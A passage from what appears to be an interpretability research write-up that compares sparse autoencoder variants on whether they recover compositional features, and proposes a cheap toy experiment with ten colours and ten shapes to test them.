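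| C²R | overlapping latents are usually redundant | may suppress related features | no |
| Matryoshka SAE | a small group can hold the general features | more computation, worse reconstruction | yes, in a toy hierarchy |
| Tree SAE | each latent has one parent | many dead latents | no |
| joint meta-SAE | parts are hard to rebuild from shared directions | 9.3% more reconstruction error | no |
| PolySAE | interactions share a small set of directions | about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 Small | no |
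| KronSAE | latents combine a base and an extension | no separate decoder directions for the parts | not applicable, since it builds pairs |
| supervised SAE | researchers can label the parts | labelled data, no discovery | yes, but the labels supplied them |

None of the unsupervised methods in the table has been tested on the case that motivates them, in which known colours and shapes combine freely. This could be done with little compute by training SAEs on a toy network with ten colours and ten shapes, leaving out some combinations. The most important thing to vary would be how often colours and shapes occur alone, since ordinary SAEs already recover parts that often occur alone. A second version with real interaction terms would show whether PolySAE keeps the parts separate while learning the interaction, or still merges them to use one fewer active latent.
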